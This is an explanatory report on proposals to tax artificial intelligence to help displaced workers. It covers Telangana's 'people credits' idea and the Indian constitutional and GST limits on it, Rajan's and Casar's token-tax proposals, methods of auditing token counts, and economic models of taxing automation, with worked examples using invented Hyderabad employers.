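Telangana could still gain if the Union taxed AI profits more heavily, because article 270 requires the Union to share income tax with the states. But the Union does not have to share a cess, which is a tax for a specific purpose, or a surcharge on an existing tax. The Union would therefore decide whether programmers in Hyderabad got any of the money from a national "AI cess" for displaced workers.

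### Sales of AI services

Sales of AI services fall under the goods and services tax (GST). Article 246A lets both Parliament and the states legislate on GST, but only Parliament can tax sales between states. Article 269A treats imports as sales between states, and article 286 bars a state from taxing services that a company supplies outside the state or imports into India.

When the insurer's GCC in Hyderabad buys access to a model from a developer in San Francisco, the service is an import. If it buys from a reseller in Bengaluru, the sale is between states. The Union levies GST on both and shares the money with the states. Telangana can levy its own GST only on sales within its borders, so a developer could avoid a special Telangana rate by selling from outside the state.

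The GST Council recommends GST rates. Under article 279A, a decision needs three quarters of the weighted vote. The Union has one third of the vote and the states together have two thirds, with Telangana's vote worth about 2% of the total. The Union can therefore block a higher rate on AI services even if every state wants it. If the Union agreed, the proposal would still need five eighths of the states' votes.

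In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the GST Council's recommendations are not binding, according to a summary in the National Digital Library of India. The finance ministry told Parliament that governments must still follow them on rates because the GST Acts tie rates to those recommendations, as Taxo's *GST Council recommendations on rates binding on Centre & States* (2022) reported. Telangana could in principle amend its own GST Act to set a different rate, but that rate would apply only to sales within the state.

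Most employers would also avoid the cost of a higher rate. A business can normally deduct the GST it pays on purchases from the GST it owes on sales, and an exporter can claim a refund. If the GCC spent 1 crore rupees on AI services and paid 18% GST, it could claim back the 18 lakh because it exports its work to its American parent. If the rate doubled, it could claim back 36 lakh. People who pay for a chatbot for personal use would bear the increase, although they have not displaced any workers.

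A separate state tax on tokens would probably fail as well. The 2016 constitutional amendment that created GST removed several of the states' older taxing powers, and no remaining entry in the State List covers services in general.

### Jobs, electricity and buildings

Entry 60 of the State List, which covers taxes on professions and employment, comes closest to a tax on jobs. But article 276 caps the tax at 2,500 rupees a year per person, a limit Parliament last raised in 1988. Telangana already charges most salaried employees 2,400 rupees, so it could add only 100. Even if all 9.39 lakh technology workers in the official count paid the extra 100, the state would raise 9.39 crore rupees, and from people who still had jobs. The charge of 2 lakh rupees per lost job in the earlier examples is 80 times the cap.

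A tax on electricity could bring in much more. Entry 53 lets a state tax the sale or consumption of electricity, so a data centre could not avoid the tax by generating its own power. If Tata's planned one-gigawatt data centre ran at full power all year, it would use 876 crore units (kilowatt-hours). At 10 paise (0.1 rupee) per unit, the tax would come to 87.6 crore rupees, not far below the lower forecast for the gig workers' fee. At one rupee per unit, it would come to 876 crore rupees, which might have persuaded the company to build in another state.

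Entry 49 lets a state tax land and buildings, and under article 243X the state can pass that power to a city. According to Verdictum, the 2024 judgment interpreted "land" to include all kinds of land. The majority also let states base a land tax on the minerals the land yields. Telangana might similarly try to tax a data centre's building according to the computing done inside it. That would be close to a token tax, and a court might well decide that it is really a tax on services.

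Telangana has clear legal authority to impose ordinary taxes on electricity and buildings, but these have little to do with jobs lost in the state. A data centre outside Hyderabad may serve customers in Europe, while an insurer's global capability centre in the city may use a model that runs in Virginia. The data centre would pay the tax though it had displaced nobody in Telangana, and the insurer's centre would pay only on its own office and electricity.

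### The welfare fee

A state would not need a taxing entry to charge a fee. Entry 47 of the Concurrent List lets Parliament and the states charge fees on any subject in that list, including employment and social security (entry 23) and the welfare of labour (entry 24). Telangana's existing fee on gig work is an example of such a fee.

The Supreme Court's Shirur Mutt judgment of 1954 is the leading case on the difference between a tax and a fee. The state of Madras had charged Hindu religious institutions up to 5% of their income to pay for supervising them. The court decided that the charge was a tax, not a fee, because the money went into general revenue and the amount had no clear link to the cost of supervision. Madras had no power to impose such a tax, so the charge was invalid.

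The Court later relaxed this test. In Sreenivasa General Traders (1983), it upheld market fees in undivided Andhra Pradesh and accepted that the services payers receive need not be worth exactly what they pay. Dewan Chand Builders (2011) is more useful to Reddy. There, the Court held that a national charge on construction costs was a fee, although builders pay it and the money funds the welfare of building workers.

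The 2011 ruling offers good support for charging GCCs and IT companies a fee to help the workers they displace. The argument for charging an AI developer is weaker, because it never employed those workers and nobody can say how many jobs its model displaced. The size of the fee also matters. If the fund planned to spend 100 crore rupees a year on retraining, a fee that raised 1,000 crore would look very much like a tax.

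Telangana would also have to avoid a conflict with Union law. Under article 254, Parliament's law prevails over a conflicting state law on a Concurrent List subject. Section 83 of the Industrial Relations Code requires employers to pay 15 days' wages into a re-skilling fund when they dismiss a worker, and employers could argue that they owe the fund nothing more. Telangana could reply that section 83 also allows a state to raise money for the fund from other sources. Its case would be stronger for jobs that companies never filled, because section 83 does not cover them.

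If the President assented, the state law would prevail in Telangana over any existing Union law it conflicts with, though Parliament could override it later. In practice, Reddy would need the consent of the BJP-led Union government.

The fee would also have to treat companies fairly wherever they put their offices. Articles 301 to 304 of the Constitution protect trade between states, and a state needs the President's approval before introducing a bill that restricts such trade. If Telangana charged a company more for moving 200 jobs to Bengaluru than for automating them, the company would have good grounds to challenge the fee.

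### Developers outside the state

Article 245 limits a state's laws to its own territory, but a state can tax an outside company if the company has a real connection with the state and the tax relates to that connection. The Supreme Court applied this test in the leading case, from 1957, which concerned crossword competitions that a company ran from Bangalore, now Bengaluru. The court upheld Bombay state's tax on the competitions because the organisers collected entries and money in Bombay.

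A developer with paying customers in Hyderabad seems to have as strong a connection to Telangana as the crossword company had to Bombay. On that reasoning, Telangana could base a fee on the developer's sales in the state, though not on its worldwide revenue. But Bombay also had an entry that let it tax gambling, and the Court classified the competitions as gambling. Telangana has no such entry for AI, and if a court decided the fee was really a tax on imported services, article 286 would forbid it.

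Tax treaties limit the Union more than they limit Telangana, because they mainly cover taxes on income. Under a typical treaty, India can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business. J. B. Mohapatra, the former head of the direct tax board, told Sangeetha G that countries have not agreed to count a digital presence as a permanent establishment. A developer in San Francisco that sells online to customers in Hyderabad may therefore owe India no tax on its business profits.

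Equipment in India can give a foreign company a taxable presence there. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes a 2007 decision in which a Delhi tax tribunal treated computer terminals in Indian travel agencies as a permanent establishment of the foreign company that controlled them. A foreign AI developer that controls servers near Hyderabad could face the same argument.

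The Union government once taxed digital companies even if they had no permanent establishment in India, charging 6% on online advertising and 2% on e-commerce. It has withdrawn both levies. Mohapatra said they raised very little, and that the United States tends to respond to such taxes with tariffs or other measures. Because Indian technology companies depend heavily on American clients, retaliation against a Telangana charge could lead to job losses in Hyderabad and in other states that had no part in the decision.

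Countries have also discussed sharing the right to tax the largest multinationals. Mohapatra described a plan for companies with revenue above 20 billion euros and profit margins above 10%. The countries where such a company does business would have shared the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that margin. For a company with revenue of 40 billion euros and a profit of 10 billion, they could together have taxed 1.5 billion of the profit. The plan stalled when the United States withdrew from the talks.

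### The Union's tax holiday

The Union's Finance Act of 2026 meanwhile lets foreign companies use Indian data centres to provide cloud services without paying Indian income tax on that business. This tax holiday lasts 21 years, from the 2026-27 tax year to 2046-47, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026).

The foreign company must buy the service from an Indian company that operates the data centre and serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Vasudevan and colleagues explain that it cannot own or operate any of the centre's infrastructure. The Indian data centre company and the reseller still pay tax on their profits. If the data centre company belongs to the same group as its foreign customer, tax officials will accept a declared profit of 15% of its costs. A data centre company with costs of 1,000 crore rupees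 would then report a profit of 150 crore and owe roughly 38 crore in tax.

At first the government also had to approve each foreign company and data centre. A second law removed that requirement and extended the tax holiday to leased data centres, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026). Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act Get President's Assent* (2026) reported that the President assented to the law on 17 August, a week after Parliament passed it. Nasscom said the changes would also help foreign groups that run global capability centres (GCCs), according to IANS's *Tax Amendment Bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

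Suppose a developer in San Francisco rents computers in Tata's data centre and sells AI services to insurers in Ohio. India would probably not tax the income from those sales, even if the computers would otherwise count as a permanent establishment. This is less clear for chatbot subscriptions. Vasudevan and colleagues think the tax holiday could cover all the income of a company that resells computing power, but not necessarily all the income of a subscription business for which the data centre is only one input. The holiday covers only income tax, so Telangana could still tax the data centre's electricity.

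Mohapatra sees a "dichotomy" between this holiday and a tax on AI, because India would exempt the production of AI services and then tax their use. But he thinks India could consider a modest levy on use, Deccan Chronicle reported. The two policies can coexist, much as a country can subsidise car factories and tax petrol. The combination would be awkward for Reddy, though, because employers in Hyderabad would pay the tax while foreign developers received the exemption.

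In *We Don't Need No Data-Centre Coddling*, the columnist T. K. Arun (2026) wants the Union to cancel the tax holiday and spend the revenue on preparing Indian industry for AI. The tax might raise less than he hopes, because some of the exempted companies would presumably use data centres in other countries instead.

Mohapatra also suggested a way to fund retraining without a new tax. A company that replaces workers with AI spends less on wages, so it makes more profit and pays more tax, and the Union could set aside the extra tax for this purpose. If an Indian insurer saved 5 lakh rupees a year by replacing a claims checker, it would pay about 1.25 lakh more in tax each year at a rate of 25%. That is five times the one-off 25,000 rupees that the national re-skilling fund would receive for her dismissal.

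This would not work for a typical GCC, whose taxable profit is a percentage of its costs. The 2026 budget proposed a standard rate of 15.5% for IT services. If a GCC on that rate cut its costs by 5 lakh rupees, its taxable profit would fall by 77,500 rupees and the Union would collect about 19,000 rupees less in tax, while the savings went to the parent company in America.

### What Telangana could enact alone

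| Version of people credits | Relevant provisions | Who could enact it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity or property tax on data centres | State List, entries 49 and 53 | Telangana alone |
| Fee on employers for jobs lost in Telangana, paid into a workers' fund | Concurrent List, entries 23, 24 and 47 | Telangana, preferably with the President's assent |
| Tax on lost jobs, paid into general revenue | Union List, entry 97 | Parliament |
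| Tax on AI companies' profits or valuations | Union List, entries 82, 85 and 86 | Parliament |
| Higher GST on AI services | Articles 246A, 269A and 279A | The Union and the states, through the GST Council |
| Fee on developers' sales in Telangana | Concurrent List, entry 47; article 286 | Doubtful for a state |
| Credits that companies trade with one another | Perhaps Concurrent List, entries 23 and 24 | Doubtful for a state |

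A court might treat a tradable credit scheme as a regulation of employment rather than a tax if companies bought credits only from one another, as India's cement plants will. The scheme would look much more like a tax if the state sold the credits to raise money for displaced workers.

Of the versions Reddy could plausibly defend in court, the fee on employers is the closest to his idea. It would fall mainly on the global capability centres and IT companies he is trying to attract. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would pay for jobs they cut at their own offices in Hyderabad, but not for jobs their customers cut by using their AI.

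Reddy's government would also have to be careful about spending the money, because a court could later decide that the fee was an unlawful tax. Companies could then seek refunds of whatever they had not passed on to customers, possibly after the state had paid the money to displaced workers.

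## Raghuram Rajan's and Greg Casar's proposals to tax AI use

The Swadeshi Jagran Manch, a group linked to the Hindu nationalist Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), asked the Union finance minister for a "robot tax" in 2024, before Reddy made his proposal. The BJP also has its roots in the RSS, so the idea has had supporters close to both of India's main national parties.

Two proposals from August 2026 answer many of the questions Reddy left open. Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, would tax employers on the AI they use. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Texas, would tax the companies that sell it. Under either plan, officials would rarely need to show that a particular job was lost to AI.

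### Rajan's tax on employers

In March, Rajan said that fears of rapid white-collar job losses might be overstated. His syndicated August column, Oman Observer's *How corporations can mitigate AI job losses* (2026), still gives several reasons for optimism, including that only 37% of American companies with at least 250 employees were using AI at all, and that companies that produce more cheaply may sell more and hire more people.

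Rajan argues for a tax on AI use because governments tax companies for employing people but not for using AI. If a worker and an AI system each cost an American employer 50,000 dollars a year, the employer also owes about 3,800 dollars in payroll taxes for the worker, so it has a reason to choose the AI even if the AI is no better. A tax on the tokens a company uses would reduce that difference. Rajan did not name a rate, but he would start low and raise it gradually to avoid discouraging companies from using AI at all.

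The argument is weaker in India. Employers contribute to the provident fund, but the money goes into the worker's own account, which makes it more like pay than a tax. The government also loses little income tax when the claims checker on 6 lakh rupees a year loses her job, because salaries at that level are normally exempt. Telangana would lose the 2,400 rupees a year it charges her in profession tax, plus some sales tax when she spends less. So an Indian token tax would have to be justified mainly by how the revenue could help her.

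Rajan said foreign AI providers would be harder to tax, but he called the problem solvable. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), a revised version of the column, he explained that the United States can't track payments to foreign providers as easily as payments to domestic ones. India would face this problem with nearly every leading developer. But Indian businesses already have to report imported services for GST, and tax officials could start with those reports.

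He also suggested a tax credit for companies that give their workers extra training. A company could claim a third of the credit for each year the worker stays employed, even if she moves to another employer. Suppose the insurer's GCC spends 60,000 rupees teaching the claims checker to investigate fraud, and the credit covers the whole cost. The GCC could claim 20,000 rupees a year for three years, provided she has a job. This is a good condition because companies would have little reason to pay for courses that don't help workers stay employed.

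But Rajan added that a government could let companies use the credit only against their token tax. If the rate were 2% and the GCC spent 1 lakh rupees a year on AI, it would owe 2,000 rupees and could use only a tenth of each year's credit. To use the full credit, it would have to spend 10 lakh rupees a year on AI. Graduates who never got a first job would gain nothing either way, because they have no employer to train them.

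### Casar's tax on developers

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on 6 August 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) and announced it the next day. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, it would tax companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, modify them or sell access to them, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses. An employer that only buys access to a model would owe nothing directly, but an Indian IT company that adapts a model for American clients might owe the tax.

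A company would pay a tax of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. That revenue would include certain dealings with affiliated companies.

For ordinary sales, the revenue calculation would always produce the larger bill. A developer that sold 100 million dollars' worth of tokens at the market price would owe 2 million dollars under the token calculation and 3 million under the revenue calculation. The token calculation would produce the larger bill only when the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue. If the same developer also processed 100 million dollars' worth of tokens for people who use its chatbot free, its tokens would be worth 200 million in total and the developer would owe 4 million.

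That example assumes that free tokens count. PRIA describes a tax on tokens processed, but Representative Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes a tax on tokens sold. If free tokens count, the rule would also deal with a developer that sells below cost to win the market, as Barua fears some will.

Casar gave a different reason for having two calculations. He said in The New York Times' *The A.I. Token Tax* that companies might redefine a token to reduce their tax. He also defended taxing AI use instead of profits, saying the revenue would grow as companies used more AI. According to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a profit tax would currently miss some of the biggest developers because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax.

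The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is at 5% or less, and they increase as it rises above that. The bill uses U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count of the unemployed. With this trigger, no one has to establish why a particular person lost her job, but a banking crisis could raise the tax as easily as AI could. The US Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Unemployment would be a worse trigger in India, where many people can't afford to be out of work and take whatever job they can find, so the count would miss a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now delivers food.

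Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because the developer may not charge for them. The bill would tax a company that deploys such a model to reduce workforce costs. The same problem arises here, because a company running a free model on its own servers would say that the model was helping its staff, and officials would have to show that it was replacing them.

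### Jobs instead of compensation

The money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, named after the agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could go to training.

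Casar chose jobs over cash because he thinks most people want to work. He is also sceptical of relying on retraining, which he compared to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic. Reddy's government has so far relied mostly on retraining.

The jobs do not appear to be reserved for people who can show that AI displaced them, so a graduate who had not found work could apply. This solves one of the worst problems with people credits. The bill would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that measures employment, $20 million a year for five years to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. Reddy asked the Union government for something similar in February.

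The House sent the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, and has not voted on it. A fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, joined the three original sponsors on 20 August. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Casar would have to introduce it again.

The proposed rates are not extreme by the industry's own standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his company would willingly pay 10% on its tokens.

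### What a 3% tax would do in Hyderabad

Suppose India charged 3% on sales of AI services and developers added the whole amount to their customers' bills. Here is what four invented employers in Hyderabad would pay, beside a people credits charge of 2 lakh rupees per lost job:

| Employer | AI spending a year | Jobs lost or never filled | Tax at 3% | People credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's GCC that replaces two claims checkers with AI | 2 lakh | 2 | 6,000 rupees | 4 lakh |
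| Hospital whose doctors use AI to read scans | 20 lakh | None | 60,000 rupees | Nothing |
| Bank's GCC that gives 500 programmers AI tools and hires 50 fewer graduates | 2.5 crore | 50 | 7.5 lakh | 1 crore |
| IT company that loses a client and dismisses 100 people | 10 lakh | 100, none because of AI | 30,000 rupees | Nothing, or 2 crore if officials blame AI |

The tax requires only the figures in the second column, which come from invoices. People credits require those in the third, which are much harder to establish. The tax is simpler, but under it the hospital, which displaces nobody, pays ten times as much as the insurer.

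A 3% tax would still raise useful money. If employers bought 50,000 rupees' worth of AI a year for each of Telangana's 9.39 lakh technology workers, it would bring in about 141 crore rupees. That would pay 2 lakh each to about 7,000 people, which is how much the official job count fell in 2024-25. The 50,000 is a guess, but a low rate can fund substantial help because every user contributes and far fewer people need help.

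The same low rate would save almost no jobs. AI does the claims checker's work for 1 lakh rupees a year, so the tax on replacing her would be 3,000 rupees, against a saving of 5 lakh. Cancelling that saving would take a rate of 500%. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by the American tax experts Gordon and Patel, describes the general conflict: a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply leaves little to tax, so one that raises substantial revenue can't slow AI down much. Casar wants both revenue and slower adoption, which he called "a feature as much as a bug" in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), but his starting rates would hardly slow adoption.

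Falling AI prices would also be a problem for a percentage tax. If the price of AI that can do the checker's job falls from 1 lakh rupees a year to 10,000, the 3% tax falls from 3,000 rupees to 300, even though she is still out of work. Total revenue might stay the same if companies responded by using ten times as much AI. A fixed charge per token would not fall with the price, but it would become a much larger share of it. For example, if the price of a million tokens fell from 500 rupees to 50, a 10-rupee charge would rise from 2% of the price to 20%.

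### Objections to taxing AI

Bloomberg's editorial board opposed AI taxes in an April 2026 editorial, which also ran in Gulf Today as *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026). The board accepts that AI may eliminate whole categories of jobs, but it compares slowing AI to delaying electrification in the 1880s and warns that a country that tried it would fall behind its competitors. It would rather improve unemployment insurance, loosen licensing rules that make it hard to change occupations, and give tax breaks for retraining.

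The board's best argument is that most jobs consist of several tasks. When AI takes over one, the worker has more time for the others, so the same software both automates and assists. This is a serious objection to people credits, which depend on separating automation from assistance, but a weaker one to a token tax, which doesn't require that distinction. The comparison with electricity is also a stronger argument against a high tax than a low one, since Indian states have taxed electricity for decades and people still use it.

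Taxes could also drive the industry abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that data centres might go to Brazil, Mexico or the United Arab Emirates if computing power were taxed, and that higher costs would deter smaller companies first. The relocation argument is strong against a tax on computers, but much weaker against a tax on sales to local customers.

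A GCC could avoid the tax more easily, though. Its American parent can buy AI for the whole company under one contract in New York and give staff in Hyderabad access. No sale takes place in India, so a tax based on invoices would not cover the Hyderabad staff's use. India could require GCCs to report their share of the parent's AI use, but officials would need usage records as well as bills.

Even if the government taxes the right company, someone else may bear the cost. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American research group, expects consumers to pay in the end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). In Hyderabad, a global capability centre would pass the tax on to its American parent, which is close to what Reddy wants. A small accounting firm would have to raise its fees or accept a lower profit.

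### Checking the count

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an American economist, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts officials could define a token. His doubt is reasonable, because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the software that splits the sentence into tokens. Telugu, the main language of Telangana, usually needs more tokens than English, so a fixed charge per token would tax a Telugu speaker more than an English speaker for asking the same question.

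Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose different rates for different languages and families of models. They also describe how a government could check the count. The cloud company that runs a developer's model would act as the auditor, in up to three stages:

1. It compares the tokens the developer reports with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to stop companies from understating what they owe.
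3. If that fails too, the developer has to show an outside auditor how the model produced its output.

The first two stages don't work yet, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could split the same text into fewer tokens, secretly use a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model uses while it reasons. Only the third stage would be reliable now, and companies would resist it to protect their trade secrets. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check it. For such cases, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor the hardware.

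A chip register is far beyond Telangana's capacity. A tax on money paid for AI needs much less monitoring, because the customer has an invoice and usually doesn't want to understate its own costs. Casar's revenue calculation therefore looks easier to enforce than his token calculation.

Irwin and colleagues also claim that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computation, because halving the computing needed for 1,000 tokens would halve a computation tax but leave the token count unchanged. This argument holds for a fixed charge per token. But their own tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also fall if the developer passed on the saving in lower prices.

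A bigger problem for Reddy is who would pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood also favour token taxes on final users because these don't discourage investment. Under such a rule, an insurer that used AI to replace its claims checkers would not pay the tax, though a student with a chatbot subscription would.

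### When economists would tax automation

The exemption for businesses follows a standard result in economics. Governments should normally avoid taxing what companies use in production, because such taxes push companies towards wasteful methods. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found an exception in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017).

Their model has routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but can observe only what people earn, not what kind of work they could do. If it is generous to everyone with a low income, highly paid workers can cut their hours and collect the same support. A robot tax raises routine wages relative to non-routine wages, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government be more generous.

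The best tax in their model is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. It lasts only while older workers who can't change occupation are still working. For younger people, the government does better to leave the wage gap alone, because the gap encourages them to learn skills that robots complement. This is a problem for Reddy's proposal, because his main worry is graduates looking for a first job. The model also has no unemployment, so it doesn't cover graduates who learn new skills and still find no work.

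Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used evidence of how technology had changed American wages to estimate the best tax on robots. According to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, they put it at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value and found that it might fall as robots spread, because each extra robot would add less to inequality. Werning said that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Casar's starting rates are in the same range, but the percentages aren't really comparable, because a company buys a robot once but uses up tokens.

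The theory that comes closest to people credits is in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, and every company in the industry loses some sales. Since each company bears only a small part of the loss it causes, all of them automate too much, and in the end their owners lose as well as the workers. Taxing profits doesn't help, because it leaves the gain from replacing one more worker as attractive as before. Only a charge for each automated task does:

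charge = share spent × share of income not replaced × wage × (1 − 1/N)

The share spent is the part of their income that workers spend on their own industry's products, and N is the number of competing companies. The paper uses illustrative values of 0.5 for the share spent and 0.7 for the income not replaced. With those values, ten companies and the claims checker's 6 lakh rupees, the charge is 0.5 × 0.7 × 6 lakh × 0.9, or 1.89 lakh rupees, which is close to the 2 lakh in the people credits examples.

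With a realistic figure for Hyderabad, the formula no longer matches Reddy's proposal. The checker works for an American insurer and doesn't buy American insurance, so the share she spends on her industry's products is close to zero, and so is the charge. Her landlord and grocer lose her business, but they aren't the ones automating. The argument would fit an Indian bank or shop chain much better than a GCC.

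These models differ on why to tax automation, but in most of those that track the tax over time, it shrinks. The taxes in Guerreiro and colleagues and in Beraja and Zorzi gradually disappear, whereas Rajan's would start low and rise, and Casar's would follow unemployment. Choi and Connell (2026) provide some support for Casar's approach. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, they extended a leading model of automation and found any fixed policy too fragile, because nobody knows yet whether AI will mostly replace workers or assist them.

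### People credits among 34 taxes

Ramzanali, who works on AI policy at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, published a list of 34 possible AI taxes in October 2026, sorted by who pays. Reddy's people credits fit at least two of the categories. His remark about companies worth trillions of dollars suggests an "AI revenue tax", which falls on AI companies and their business customers. His comparison with carbon credits suggests a "displaced worker surcharge", which falls on employers. Casar's bill combines the revenue tax with a token tax. The re-skilling fund in India's Industrial Relations Code is already a small layoff tax.

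The list also includes a tax on data centres' electricity, one of the few options that Telangana clearly has the power to adopt. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that in August Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a bill in the US House to charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, which is a little under one rupee. At that rate, Tata's planned data centre alone would owe several times what the 3% tax on AI sales raised in the example above. Ramzanali doesn't recommend any one tax over the others.

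In November 2026 Nasscom, the trade association for India's technology employers, instead requested a public AI transformation fund. Reddy wants companies to pay for the disruption AI causes, whereas a public fund would leave at least part of the cost to taxpayers. A tax on AI sales could finance such a fund, and a 3% rate would barely affect most employers. But if the fund subsidised the same companies' move to AI, they could recover their tax without any of the money reaching the claims checker.
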